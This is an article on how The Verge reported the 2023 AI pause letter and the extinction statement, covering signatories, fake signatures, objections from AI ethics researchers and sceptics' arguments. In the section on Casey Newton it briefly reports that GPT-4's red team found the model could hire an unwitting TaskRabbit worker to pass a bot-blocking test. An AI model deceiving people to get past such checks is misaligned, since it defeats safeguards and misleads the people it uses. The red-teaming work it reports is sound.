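# The Verge's coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

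## The two statements and the publication that reported them

In the spring of 2023, two short public documents brought worries about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from research circles into general news. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, dated 22 March and widely reported a week later, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, a signed 22-word sentence published on 30 May, ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both organisations are American nonprofits. The Verge, an online technology publication based in New York, reported on each document as the news broke.

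### The Verge in 2023

The publisher Vox Media launched The Verge on 1 November 2011 with a team of journalists who had left the gadget site Engadget. By the company's own count, the site started with 4 million unique visitors. Nilay Patel, one of the Engadget group, became editor-in-chief in 2014 and still holds the post. The Verge's articles were free to read in 2023, and it introduced a subscription for some of them in December 2024. The Desk (2026) and AdExchanger's *What Remains Of Vox Media Is Getting Bought By Penske Media Corp* reported that Penske Media, which also owns *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, agreed in June 2026 to buy The Verge and several sister titles from Vox Media.

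A redesign in September 2022 had made the home page resemble a social media feed, with posts of a sentence or a paragraph between full articles. In 2023 the site covered AI in news reports, these short posts, opinion columns and podcasts. The main podcasts were The Vergecast, a talk show on technology news, and Decoder, on which Patel interviews executives.

Many of the short posts pass on another outlet's reporting with a joke attached, so they need careful reading. Vincent's author page at The Verge, *James Vincent*, has typical examples from that spring. In one, he notes that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had mentioned AI more than 200 times on their earnings calls in one week. In another, he relays a Reuters story about a law school's rules for students who use chatbots, and in a third he more or less admires a pizza advertisement made with AI tools in three hours.

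James Vincent wrote The Verge's main news report on each document: *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause* (March 2023) and *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* (May 2023). He is a journalist based in Britain who specialised in AI at The Verge and has since left. According to his guest profile on the website of Science Friday, an American radio programme, he also wrote *Beyond Measure*, a book on the history of systems of measurement.

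### The pause letter

The AI race criticised in the letter was only a few months old. The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it (Murray 2023). ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to produce plausible text. In February Microsoft, OpenAI's chief backer, released a chatbot that told a journalist to leave his wife. Google and others rushed to release rivals. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that could compose songs and summarise long documents as well as converse, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

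The Future of Life Institute had worked on large-scale technological dangers since 2014. Its co-founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Fortune (2023) described it as one of the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. The institute's staff drafted the letter. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), they consulted the heads of several AI nonprofits and two prominent researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The other signatories saw the text only when asked to sign.

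The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) starts from the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It asks whether people should automate every job, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda. It argues that such decisions do not belong to "unelected tech leaders", and that companies should build powerful systems only when there is good reason to expect benefits and manageable risks. It also cites OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and for leading developers to limit the growth of computing power behind new models, and argues that this point had arrived.

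The signatories asked for a pause only in the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Training is the stage at which a developer creates a model by running data through it on thousands of chips, so companies could have kept selling and using their existing models, including GPT-4, and most AI research could have continued. In its FAQs, the institute referred to "a very small pool of actors" able to train such systems.

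The letter contains no measure of power, which made it harder to say which systems the pause would cover. Two days after the story broke, the institute suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run, which it called a good proxy for the resulting system's power. A pause could then cover every run above a set amount. But OpenAI had not disclosed the amount used for GPT-4, so outsiders could only have estimated the threshold.

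The pause was also to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". These conditions address competition, since a company that paused alone would give its rivals six months to gain ground, and one that announced a pause might continue in secret. The institute thought the laboratories might welcome a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment from all of them would relieve that pressure. Neither the letter nor the FAQs describe an inspection procedure. The closest thing is the letter's demand for oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, but no such tracking existed when the institute asked for the pause to begin.

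The letter asked the companies to pause voluntarily, but if they did not agree quickly, it called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not specify how long "quickly" was, which governments should act or under what law. On 12 April the institute followed up with policy recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause*.

During the six-month pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. A system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and it is a demanding one for a technology that, according to the letter, its makers cannot understand or reliably control. The supporting footnote cites a weaker standard. Under the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable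 safety risk", and a system could meet that test while leaving considerable doubt about its safety.

Besides the pause, the signatories wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of computing power, ways to mark synthetic content and trace leaked models, and auditing and certification. They also wanted legal liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The institute conceded in its FAQs that this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause was meant to gather the political will for it. The letter cited human cloning and the alteration of inheritable human genes as precedents for holding back a technology. The FAQs add the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

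Anyone could add a name through a form on the Future of Life Institute's website. More than 1,100 people had signed by the night of Tuesday 28 March, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* soon put the total at 1,125. The institute's counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026. Some early names were false, and the institute stopped displaying new ones while it checked them. On the page of another of its open letters, the institute describes its checks as email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a staff member.

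### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, based in San Francisco, researches the large-scale risks of AI and campaigns to reduce them. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is a computer scientist. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The sentence contains no remedy, so people could sign it in good conscience whether they favoured a pause, a licensing system, an international treaty, more research money or faster work by the companies that seem most careful. It also gives no probability or date. Putting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war indicates how much attention the risk deserves, and people can agree on that while disagreeing widely about how likely the disaster is. Hendrycks kept the text short to avoid quarrels over details.

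In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety said it wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern, meaning that each would know the others were worried and know that the others knew of their own worry. On this account, the list of names mattered as much as the sentence, and the Center took more care with it initially than the Future of Life Institute had with its own list. The Center reported in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

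Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, a report for *The New York Times*, counted more than 350 signatories at launch and described them all as executives, researchers and engineers in AI. The press release describes a wider group that includes philosophers, lawyers, climate scientists and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety lists names without a running total, and it kept adding them. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu appear near the top of its later *Statement on AI Risk* page but were not on the list of 31 May.

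### Who signed which

The two lists overlap, though most of the best-known names appear on only one. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) confirms that Bengio, who founded that Montreal institute, signed the letter. e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) reproduces the early pause-letter list, with Bengio first and Russell second. Both also appear on the Center's list.

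| Signatory | Position in spring 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of Mila | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, Berkeley | Yes | Yes |
| Max Tegmark | MIT physicist, Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque | Chief executive of Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
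| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter | Yes | No |
| Steve Wozniak | Co-founder of Apple | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, Toronto; formerly at Google | No | Yes |

The heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. In the pause letter's first days, The Decoder found three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the signatories and nobody from OpenAI. Two months later, Altman signed the extinction statement, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and many other OpenAI employees. Hassabis also signed, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers. Meta was the exception among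 the large developers. The Center noted in its press release that none of Meta's leaders had signed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign either.

The company heads' reasons for signing the extinction statement but not the pause letter are partly on record. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, a column for *Fortune*, recalled Altman's complaint that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer also offered a less charitable explanation, that a sentence about extinction makes the companies' technology sound powerful and commits them to nothing. Hinton, by contrast, had held back from criticising any company while he worked for Google, which he had left by the time the statement appeared. The signatures alone don't show whether signatories were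 sincerely alarmed or signed out of convenience, but they do show that agreement about the danger extended well beyond agreement about a pause.

### Existential risk and present harms

Both documents became part of an older dispute over which dangers of AI deserve attention. Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation and the exploitation of workers. AI ethics researchers, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, study mainly these harms and the power of the companies behind AI. They objected to both documents because they think talk of extinction draws attention and political effort away from people whom AI is hurting now. Meyer quotes Bender's reply to the extinction statement, in which she said people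 should worry about the harm corporations do in AI's name and not about Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Some critics traced the pause letter to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The organisers answered that the two concerns are compatible. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among harms that "merit work to solve", and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Hendrycks said in the Center's press release that governments had to deal with immediate risks and also build safeguards early, since the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either. Much of the disagreement is about how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and whether attention to that possibility reduces attention to other problems. Meyer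 asked the second question of the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had signed the extinction statement despite the risk of distracting from climate change. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, but still hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

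## Late March 2023: how The Verge reported the pause letter and its critics

James Vincent's report of 29 March is about 400 words long, much of it quoted from the pause letter. Its headline was "Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause on 'giant AI experiments'", and its text began with "well-known AI researchers — and Elon Musk". Both phrasings use Musk's fame but list him separately from the researchers, whose expertise gave the letter its weight.

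Vincent named eight other signatories: four public figures (the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Steve Wozniak, Jaan Tallinn and the politician Andrew Yang) and four people from AI (Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Emad Mostaque and Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who often criticises large language models). Vincent introduced Tallinn only as a co-founder of Skype. He did not mention that Tallinn had also co-founded the institute behind the letter, or that Musk had given the institute money. Two of the AI signatories soon qualified their support. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, Marcus called the letter imperfect but right in spirit, and Mostaque tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

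The Future of Life Institute's letter described a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody can understand or reliably control. Vincent quoted the words on either side of that phrase but replaced the phrase itself with "machine learning systems", which made the letter sound less alarming. He also left out the letter's questions about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. His account was mostly about companies releasing products too fast. Many of the letter's critics would have agreed with this sober reading, but it left out the claims they were about to attack.

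Vincent thought the letter was "unlikely to have any effect on the current climate in AI research", because companies such as Google and Microsoft were rushing out products, often setting aside safety and ethics concerns they had previously professed. But he also saw it as a sign of growing opposition to releasing products first and fixing them later, and thought this opposition might reach "actual legislators". He cited no source for either prediction. The first was a common view that week. In *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (March 2023), Devin Coldewey of the technology site TechCrunch thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that any major company would agree to pause.

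The Verge's report quotes the letter but none of its critics or supporters. The same day, *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), published by the Boston public broadcaster GBH, quoted one critic, Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann. He liked the idea of a pause but found the letter vague and weak on the problems of regulation. He also called Musk's signature hypocritical, given how hard Tesla had fought against accountability for its self-driving cars.

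### The false signatures

Vincent warned readers to be cautious about new names on the list of signatories because people were reportedly adding some as a joke. He gave Sam Altman's name as an example and drily noted that Altman was partly responsible for the AI race.

Brandon Gorrell of the technology publication Pirate Wires covered the fake signatures in more detail in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Altman's and Bill Gates's names had both appeared at the top of the list before the institute lifted its press embargo. Altman's was more startling because it implied that he wanted his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared once the letter was circulating widely, and the rapper Ja Rule's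 name appeared near the top. Vice also found fake signatures for China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's Yann LeCun.

The Future of Life Institute said it had stopped displaying new signatures because of "high demand," which was at best part of the reason. Two days after Vincent's report, the institute gave a fuller explanation in its FAQs. Someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media too early, and people had "maliciously" added others' names before the institute was ready. The institute now vouched for the signatories at the top of the list, but not for the many below them. Gorrell reported that Musk and Mostaque had confirmed their signatures to a Reuters journalist, and that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had vouched for Bengio and Harari. So at least four of the people Vincent had named had really signed, and his warning about the rest of the list was justified.

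### The ethics researchers' objections

A more serious complaint came from people whose work the letter cited. The letter's first sentence states that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The supporting footnote begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They use "stochastic parrot" to mean a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute over the paper led to their departure. The footnote also cites books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's own *Life 3.0*, which deal with machines far more capable than people.

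Bender objected at once on Twitter. As Vice reported, she wrote that the risks in the paper "have never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about the concentration of power in a few hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information people rely on and to the natural environment.

On 31 March the four authors published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and said they had made some of them first. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their example, provenance and watermarking systems that help people tell real media from synthetic. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these proposals.

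They used "hype" to mean talk of powerful digital minds, which they argued exaggerates what the systems can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. People who believe this may trust a chatbot too readily, or blame the machine for harm when the company that built it is responsible. The four were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter and that it had received favourable press.

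They attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of AI systems already in use. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces the three harms they considered most pressing:

- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to make products that profit a few
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and endangers the information ecosystem
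- the concentration of power in few hands, which worsens social inequality

The charge of longtermism is the weakest part of the statement. Longtermism may explain why the institute cares about extinction, but someone with no interest in the far future would still mind losing control of civilisation in their own lifetime. Whether that could happen depends on what AI systems can do and how people deploy them, not on the organisers' philosophy.

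The four also objected to the idea of a pause itself. The letter proposed giving society time to "adapt" and institutions time to cope with the disruption AI would cause. The four rejected the idea that society must adjust to whatever "a few privileged individuals" decide to build. They wrote that the race to larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They argued that it results from decisions made for profit, and that regulation can change those decisions. On this view, a pause would slow development but leave companies to choose its direction.

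They wanted regulation to enforce transparency, so that people would always know when they were looking at synthetic media, and organisations that build AI systems would have to document and disclose their models' training data and architecture, or internal design. They also wanted these organisations to be accountable for their products' output and responsible for making tools that are safe to use. The statement's summary adds protection against exploitative labour practices to these demands.

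Some of this is close to the letter, which also asked for auditing and for liability when AI causes harm. Its signatories shared the worry about concentrated power. At a press conference that week, Bengio described a conflict between democratic values and the way companies were developing AI, and Tegmark warned of losing control to "unelected people in tech companies". The proposals differed in their practical effect on GPT-4, since a duty to disclose training data would have applied to it immediately, while the pause would have left it on sale. Gebru found it ironic that the letter's supporters wanted to stop anything stronger than GPT-4 but ignored the many concerns about GPT-4 itself.

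### Mitchell, Dori-Hacohen and Tegmark's reply

Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. She said the letter took questionable ideas for granted, and in doing so set out priorities and a story about AI that suited the institute's supporters. She also said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

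Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the same footnote cites, had a different complaint. She had co-written a paper on how current and near-term AI might contribute to existential risk, which argued that systems already in use could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's survival. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", and added that some very important risks get less attention because they are not existential. She shared concerns with both sides of the usual division between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present systems. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda, citing a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it.

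Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing someone in the footnote "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they support the letter. This is reasonable as a general rule, but the critics disputed the sentence itself, which attributes profound risks to systems with human-competitive intelligence. Bender and her co-authors had attributed the harm to how people build and use much more limited systems, and Dori-Hacohen had argued that AI did not need human-level intelligence to be harmful. The institute could have avoided the quarrel by citing both papers for the plainer claim that AI systems pose serious risks. Not every cited researcher objected. Dan Hendrycks, who appears in the same footnote and would organise the extinction statement two months later, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely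 but devastating events.

The institute answered the charge of hype in its FAQs. It assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task, was possible and might come sooner than many expected. It admitted that it might be wrong but thought the implications would be profound if it was right. It argued that readers who rejected this assumption could still worry about misuse, and cited researchers who had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. This is a fair argument for preparing, but a weaker one for starting with a pause on larger models, since the drug-design model already existed.

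The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that the long-term worries were valid but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. He also expected the letter's exaggerations to lead companies to lock down their models further, which would make the risks harder for outsiders to study and fix. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, agreed with the institute that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

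### Casey Newton's case for slowing down

The Verge covered part of this criticism in a guest column by Casey Newton, a technology journalist who edits the newsletter Platformer. He wrote it the day before the ethics researchers' joint statement came out. The column first appeared in Platformer as *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, and The Verge ran it under a milder headline, *Why the AI industry could stand to slow down a little* (March 2023).

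Newton cited Bender's description of the letter as a "hot mess" and her argument that prophecies of doom help AI companies by making them look more powerful than they are. He found the false signatures embarrassing for a group worried about AI-powered deception. He also cited the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who was more concerned about business models than speed because AI systems funded by advertising might become very good at manipulating people. Newton called these criticisms "good and necessary" but still supported the pause.

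The statement that Musk primarily funded the institute, which Newton repeated from *Forbes*, needs correcting. Reuters had called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor and then corrected this to "a major" donor. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 and served as an external adviser, according to Fox Business. PC Gamer reported that his foundation's gift of about €3.5 million in 2021 made it the institute's largest listed donor. But the largest donor may still provide less than half of an institute's money. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and dismissed the idea that it was a scheme to slow Musk's competitors. Newton already applied "a pretty steep discount" to anything Musk said, and his argument did not rely on Musk.

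That argument was about how quickly society can absorb a new technology. In four months Newton had gone from mild interest in AI to being fooled by a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. Someone had used the image generator Midjourney to make plausible pictures of Donald Trump's arrest. Technology platforms were cutting their AI ethics staff, a language model leaked from Meta was soon running on a laptop, and OpenAI was connecting GPT-4 to the internet through plug-ins. Government would need time to decide what to allow. Newton saw a short pause on larger models as a minor request that would let people observe the effects of GPT-4 and its rivals before anything stronger arrived.

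But most of his examples come from systems already in use, which the pause would not have affected. Midjourney would have kept producing pictures, people could still have run the leaked model on laptops, and OpenAI could have kept adding plug-ins to GPT-4. Newton also expected that "no larger models will be released" during the pause, but the letter covers only training, so a company could have released a stronger model it had already trained.

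His comparison with social media has a similar weakness. Newton had learned from covering social media that lies spread faster than anyone can moderate them, and that platforms became more resilient when they slowed viral posts or added context to them. Those measures act on material already in circulation. The closest equivalent for AI would be limits on how companies release and connect their models, or the "violet teaming" that he borrowed from the researcher Aviv Ovadya. Ovadya had worked on OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, which attacked the model before release to find its faults. The team found, for instance, that the model could hire an unwitting worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out. In violet teaming, which companies could do with or without a pause, experts in fields such as education, journalism and the military would also examine a model's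 likely effects on their institutions before release and help those institutions prepare.

If slow government is the problem, a six-month pause is also probably too short, unless the pause itself speeds up legislation. Newton called the government "sclerotic", and the institute conceded that its proposed reforms would take longer than the pause.

A narrower version of Newton's case still holds. Each new generation of models raises questions before anyone has settled the last ones, and a pause would at least prevent new ones for a while. This argument assumes that stronger models would bring further disruption, but it doesn't depend on believing in digital minds or extinction. Newton himself wrote that nobody needs to have "fallen for AI hype" to want answers, and he allowed that slowing down was not a complete solution. In effect, he arrived at the institute's remedy from premises much closer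 to those of its critics, though he did not address their objection that speed is the wrong thing to regulate.

### The complaint against GPT-4

On 30 March, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an AI policy group, filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter. Adi Robertson, The Verge's senior technology and policy editor, reported the complaint the same day in *FTC should stop OpenAI from launching new GPT models*. Robertson noted Rotenberg's signature and the similarity between the complaint and the letter, which both sought slower development and stricter government oversight.

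Most of the harms in the complaint, however, were ones that the ethics researchers wanted regulators to address. Robertson listed tailored propaganda, malicious code, biased training data that could lead to unfair preferences in hiring, and a recent bug that had exposed ChatGPT users' conversation histories, and possibly their payment details, to other users. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had broken the law against unfair and deceptive practices by releasing GPT-4 commercially "with full knowledge of these risks". It also counted hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, as deception.

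CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) argued that GPT-4 met none of the requirements in FTC guidance that AI should be transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound while fostering accountability. It asked for an investigation, a halt to further commercial releases, and independent assessment of models before any future launch. Robertson reported that it also sought firm rules for generative AI and a public tool for reporting problems, like the one consumers use to report fraud.

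The FTC complaint went further than the pause letter by targeting a product already on the market. It also asked an existing agency to use an existing law, while the letter had named neither. The FTC had warned in earlier years that biased AI could lead to enforcement, but Robertson described its work on AI tools as still relatively informal and thought an investigation of OpenAI would be "a major escalation". The institute welcomed the complaint in its FAQs as a sign of momentum. A signatory had used the attention around the letter to press a complaint about bias, privacy and deception, which is some evidence that alarm about future systems need not draw effort away from present harms. It is only one case, though, and Rotenberg's group already worked on AI policy.

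The Verge's weekly podcast discussed AI the next day. *The swaggy AI Pope and Apple headset rumors* (2023), an episode of The Vergecast with Nilay Patel, Alex Cranz and David Pierce, was mainly about improvements in image generators and rumours about Apple's developer conference, according to its listing. The further reading includes Vincent's report on the letter, Robertson's on the complaint, a piece on the fake Pope, and another on how hard it is to worry about AI when its output is so funny.

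## April to June 2023: sceptical commentary, the extinction statement and a public poll

At an MIT event in mid-April, Sam Altman answered a question about the pause letter and complained that it lacked technical nuance. He also said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that sense. James Vincent reported the remarks on 14 April in The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5*, and spent most of the article explaining why they should not reassure anyone.

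Altman had given one reason himself when he said OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" with safety issues that the letter had "totally left out". He was right about the omission, since the signatories wanted to pause only the training of stronger systems. The point was also convenient for him, because he made it without offering to pause that other work. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also told the audience OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. That suggests some caution about releases, but it also means outsiders had to take the company's word for what it was training at any given time.

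### The fallacy of version numbers

Vincent thought Altman's denial meant little, because OpenAI decides which of its models to call GPT-5. It had already released a GPT-3.5, and Vincent thought a GPT-4.5 might come next. The company could also make GPT-4 more useful without changing its number, for example by connecting it to the internet. Other companies were building tools that let AI systems act on a user's behalf. So Altman could truthfully say that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 while its products became much more capable.

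Vincent called the underlying mistake "the fallacy of version numbers", the assumption that each new number marks a real and steady gain in what a product can do. He traced it to consumer technology. Software developers number versions to track changes, and phone makers imitate them, but Vincent regarded the phone makers' numbers as marketing. Buyers assume that an iPhone 35 must be better than an iPhone 34 because 35 is bigger. The numbers show the order of release, but not how much better a new phone is, in what ways, or whether the next one will improve as much.

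He saw the same reasoning in predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some came from "hucksters" on Twitter who expected it within years because the numbers kept rising. But he also criticised better-informed commentators who drew graphs of a rising line with axes labelled "progress" and "time". He thought they relied on such rhetoric because many claims about superintelligence are "essentially unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation could prove them wrong. He gave no example, but someone who predicts superintelligence without giving a date or a test for recognising it can always say it is still coming, and a graph of "progress" without units is similarly hard to disprove.

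This criticism doesn't apply to forecasts that name a task, a standard of performance and a year, because they can be proved wrong. Vincent wanted more forecasts of this kind. He thought the debate should focus on capabilities, through demonstrations of what the systems "can and can't do" and predictions of how this might change. GPT-4's pass in a simulated bar exam, which SiliconANGLE reported, is one such demonstration. It is more informative than the version number 4, although it leaves open whether the model could do a lawyer's job.

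The argument also shows a weakness in the pause letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute later suggested measuring the computation used in training, which would have dealt with misleading names but not with abilities that a company adds after training, such as internet access.

Vincent did not dismiss fears about safety. He wrote that AI systems were improving rapidly and were "not fully under our control", and that there are both good and bad arguments about the danger. Exposing a bad argument does not refute the good ones, and the next model might be much stronger whatever OpenAI called it. He ended by asking whether the absence of GPT-5 mattered "when GPT-4 is still not fully understood". His main worry was therefore close to Casey Newton's two weeks earlier, that society already had enough to deal with in the systems on the market.

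### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google gave the warnings a prominent new advocate. Thomas Ricker, in *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google with regrets and fears* (May 2023), summarised Hinton's interview with *The New York Times*. Hinton had spent more than a decade at Google, which had bought a company he started with two of his students. The three had developed a neural network, a program that learned from examples to recognise things like cats and flowers in photographs. Ricker wrote that this work led to ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, Bard. Hinton said that part of him now regretted the work.

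Hinton's immediate worry was that fake text and images would leave people unable to tell "what is true anymore". Later, he feared, AI would eliminate routine jobs and, as it began to write and run its own code, possibly humanity. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Ricker's short report gives no new estimate from Hinton and doesn't explain how self-written code would lead to extinction, so readers had to rely largely on Hinton's reputation. But he had left his job to speak freely, which made it harder to dismiss him as someone promoting a product.

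Hinton's account also supported the pause letter's concern about competition. He had been happy with Google's conduct until Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, and Google responded with a "code red". He thought such competition might be impossible to stop. Ricker included a reply from Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who said the company remained committed to a responsible approach, and added a tweet in which Hinton clarified his view of Google's record.

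Hinton had not signed the pause letter, but he was among the first people to see the extinction statement. According to Roose, the organisers first shared it with a few prominent experts, and it then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed it.

### The Verge's report on the extinction statement

On 30 May, The Verge published Vincent's report, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, with a prediction in the subheading that the statement "will divide experts". Vincent named four signatories, Demis Hassabis, Altman, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the same four named in the opening sentence of the Center for AI Safety's press release. He noted that Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed, but did not report LeCun's reasons.

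Vincent quoted Dan Hendrycks's interview with *The New York Times* to explain why the statement was so short. Hendrycks had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced their worries only in private. He wanted to correct the belief that there were only "a handful of doomers", a remark The Verge displayed as a pull quote.

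Vincent saw the statement's brevity as a response to the reception of the pause letter. Some experts had thought the letter overstated the danger, while others accepted the danger but disliked the remedy. Leaving out any remedy avoided the second disagreement but not the first. Meyer noted that Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking nuance, yet had now signed a 22-word statement with hardly any more. This is a weak objection, because people who call for a pause need to specify what should stop, while people who only want a danger to have higher priority can leave the details for later.

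Vincent described the wider debate as familiar in outline but "often interminable" in its details, which rested on hypothetical scenarios. People who feared extinction pointed to the rapid improvement of large language models and expected it to continue. They also thought that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might become impossible to control. The sceptics in Vincent's report disputed only the claim that AI would become that capable.

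The sceptics gave the example of self-driving cars, on which companies had spent years and billions, and which Vincent described as "still far from a reality". They asked what chance AI had of matching every other human accomplishment in the coming years if it could not handle this fairly mundane task.

This argument had some force in 2023 as a point about timing, since neither money nor impressive demonstrations guarantee a reliable product. But it assumes that all tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, with driving near the bottom, so that a machine that can't drive can't do anything harder. GPT-4 had already passed a simulated bar exam, which most people who can drive could not do. Vincent had objected in April to showing AI's progress as a single rising line, and the sceptics he described were making a similar mistake. An AI system also doesn't need to match every human accomplishment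 to be dangerous, as Shiri Dori-Hacohen had argued in March. And the extinction statement gave no date, so slow progress on self-driving cars could not refute it.

Vincent ended by writing that both sides agreed existing AI systems were already a threat, because they enabled mass surveillance, powered faulty "predictive policing" software and made misinformation easier to create. This was true, but the AI ethics researchers also believed that warnings about extinction drew attention away from those harms. Vincent's report doesn't mention this objection and quotes no critic of the statement. A reader could easily have concluded that the whole dispute was about how capable AI would become, but many critics were objecting to the companies' influence over the debate.

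### The charge of self-serving hype

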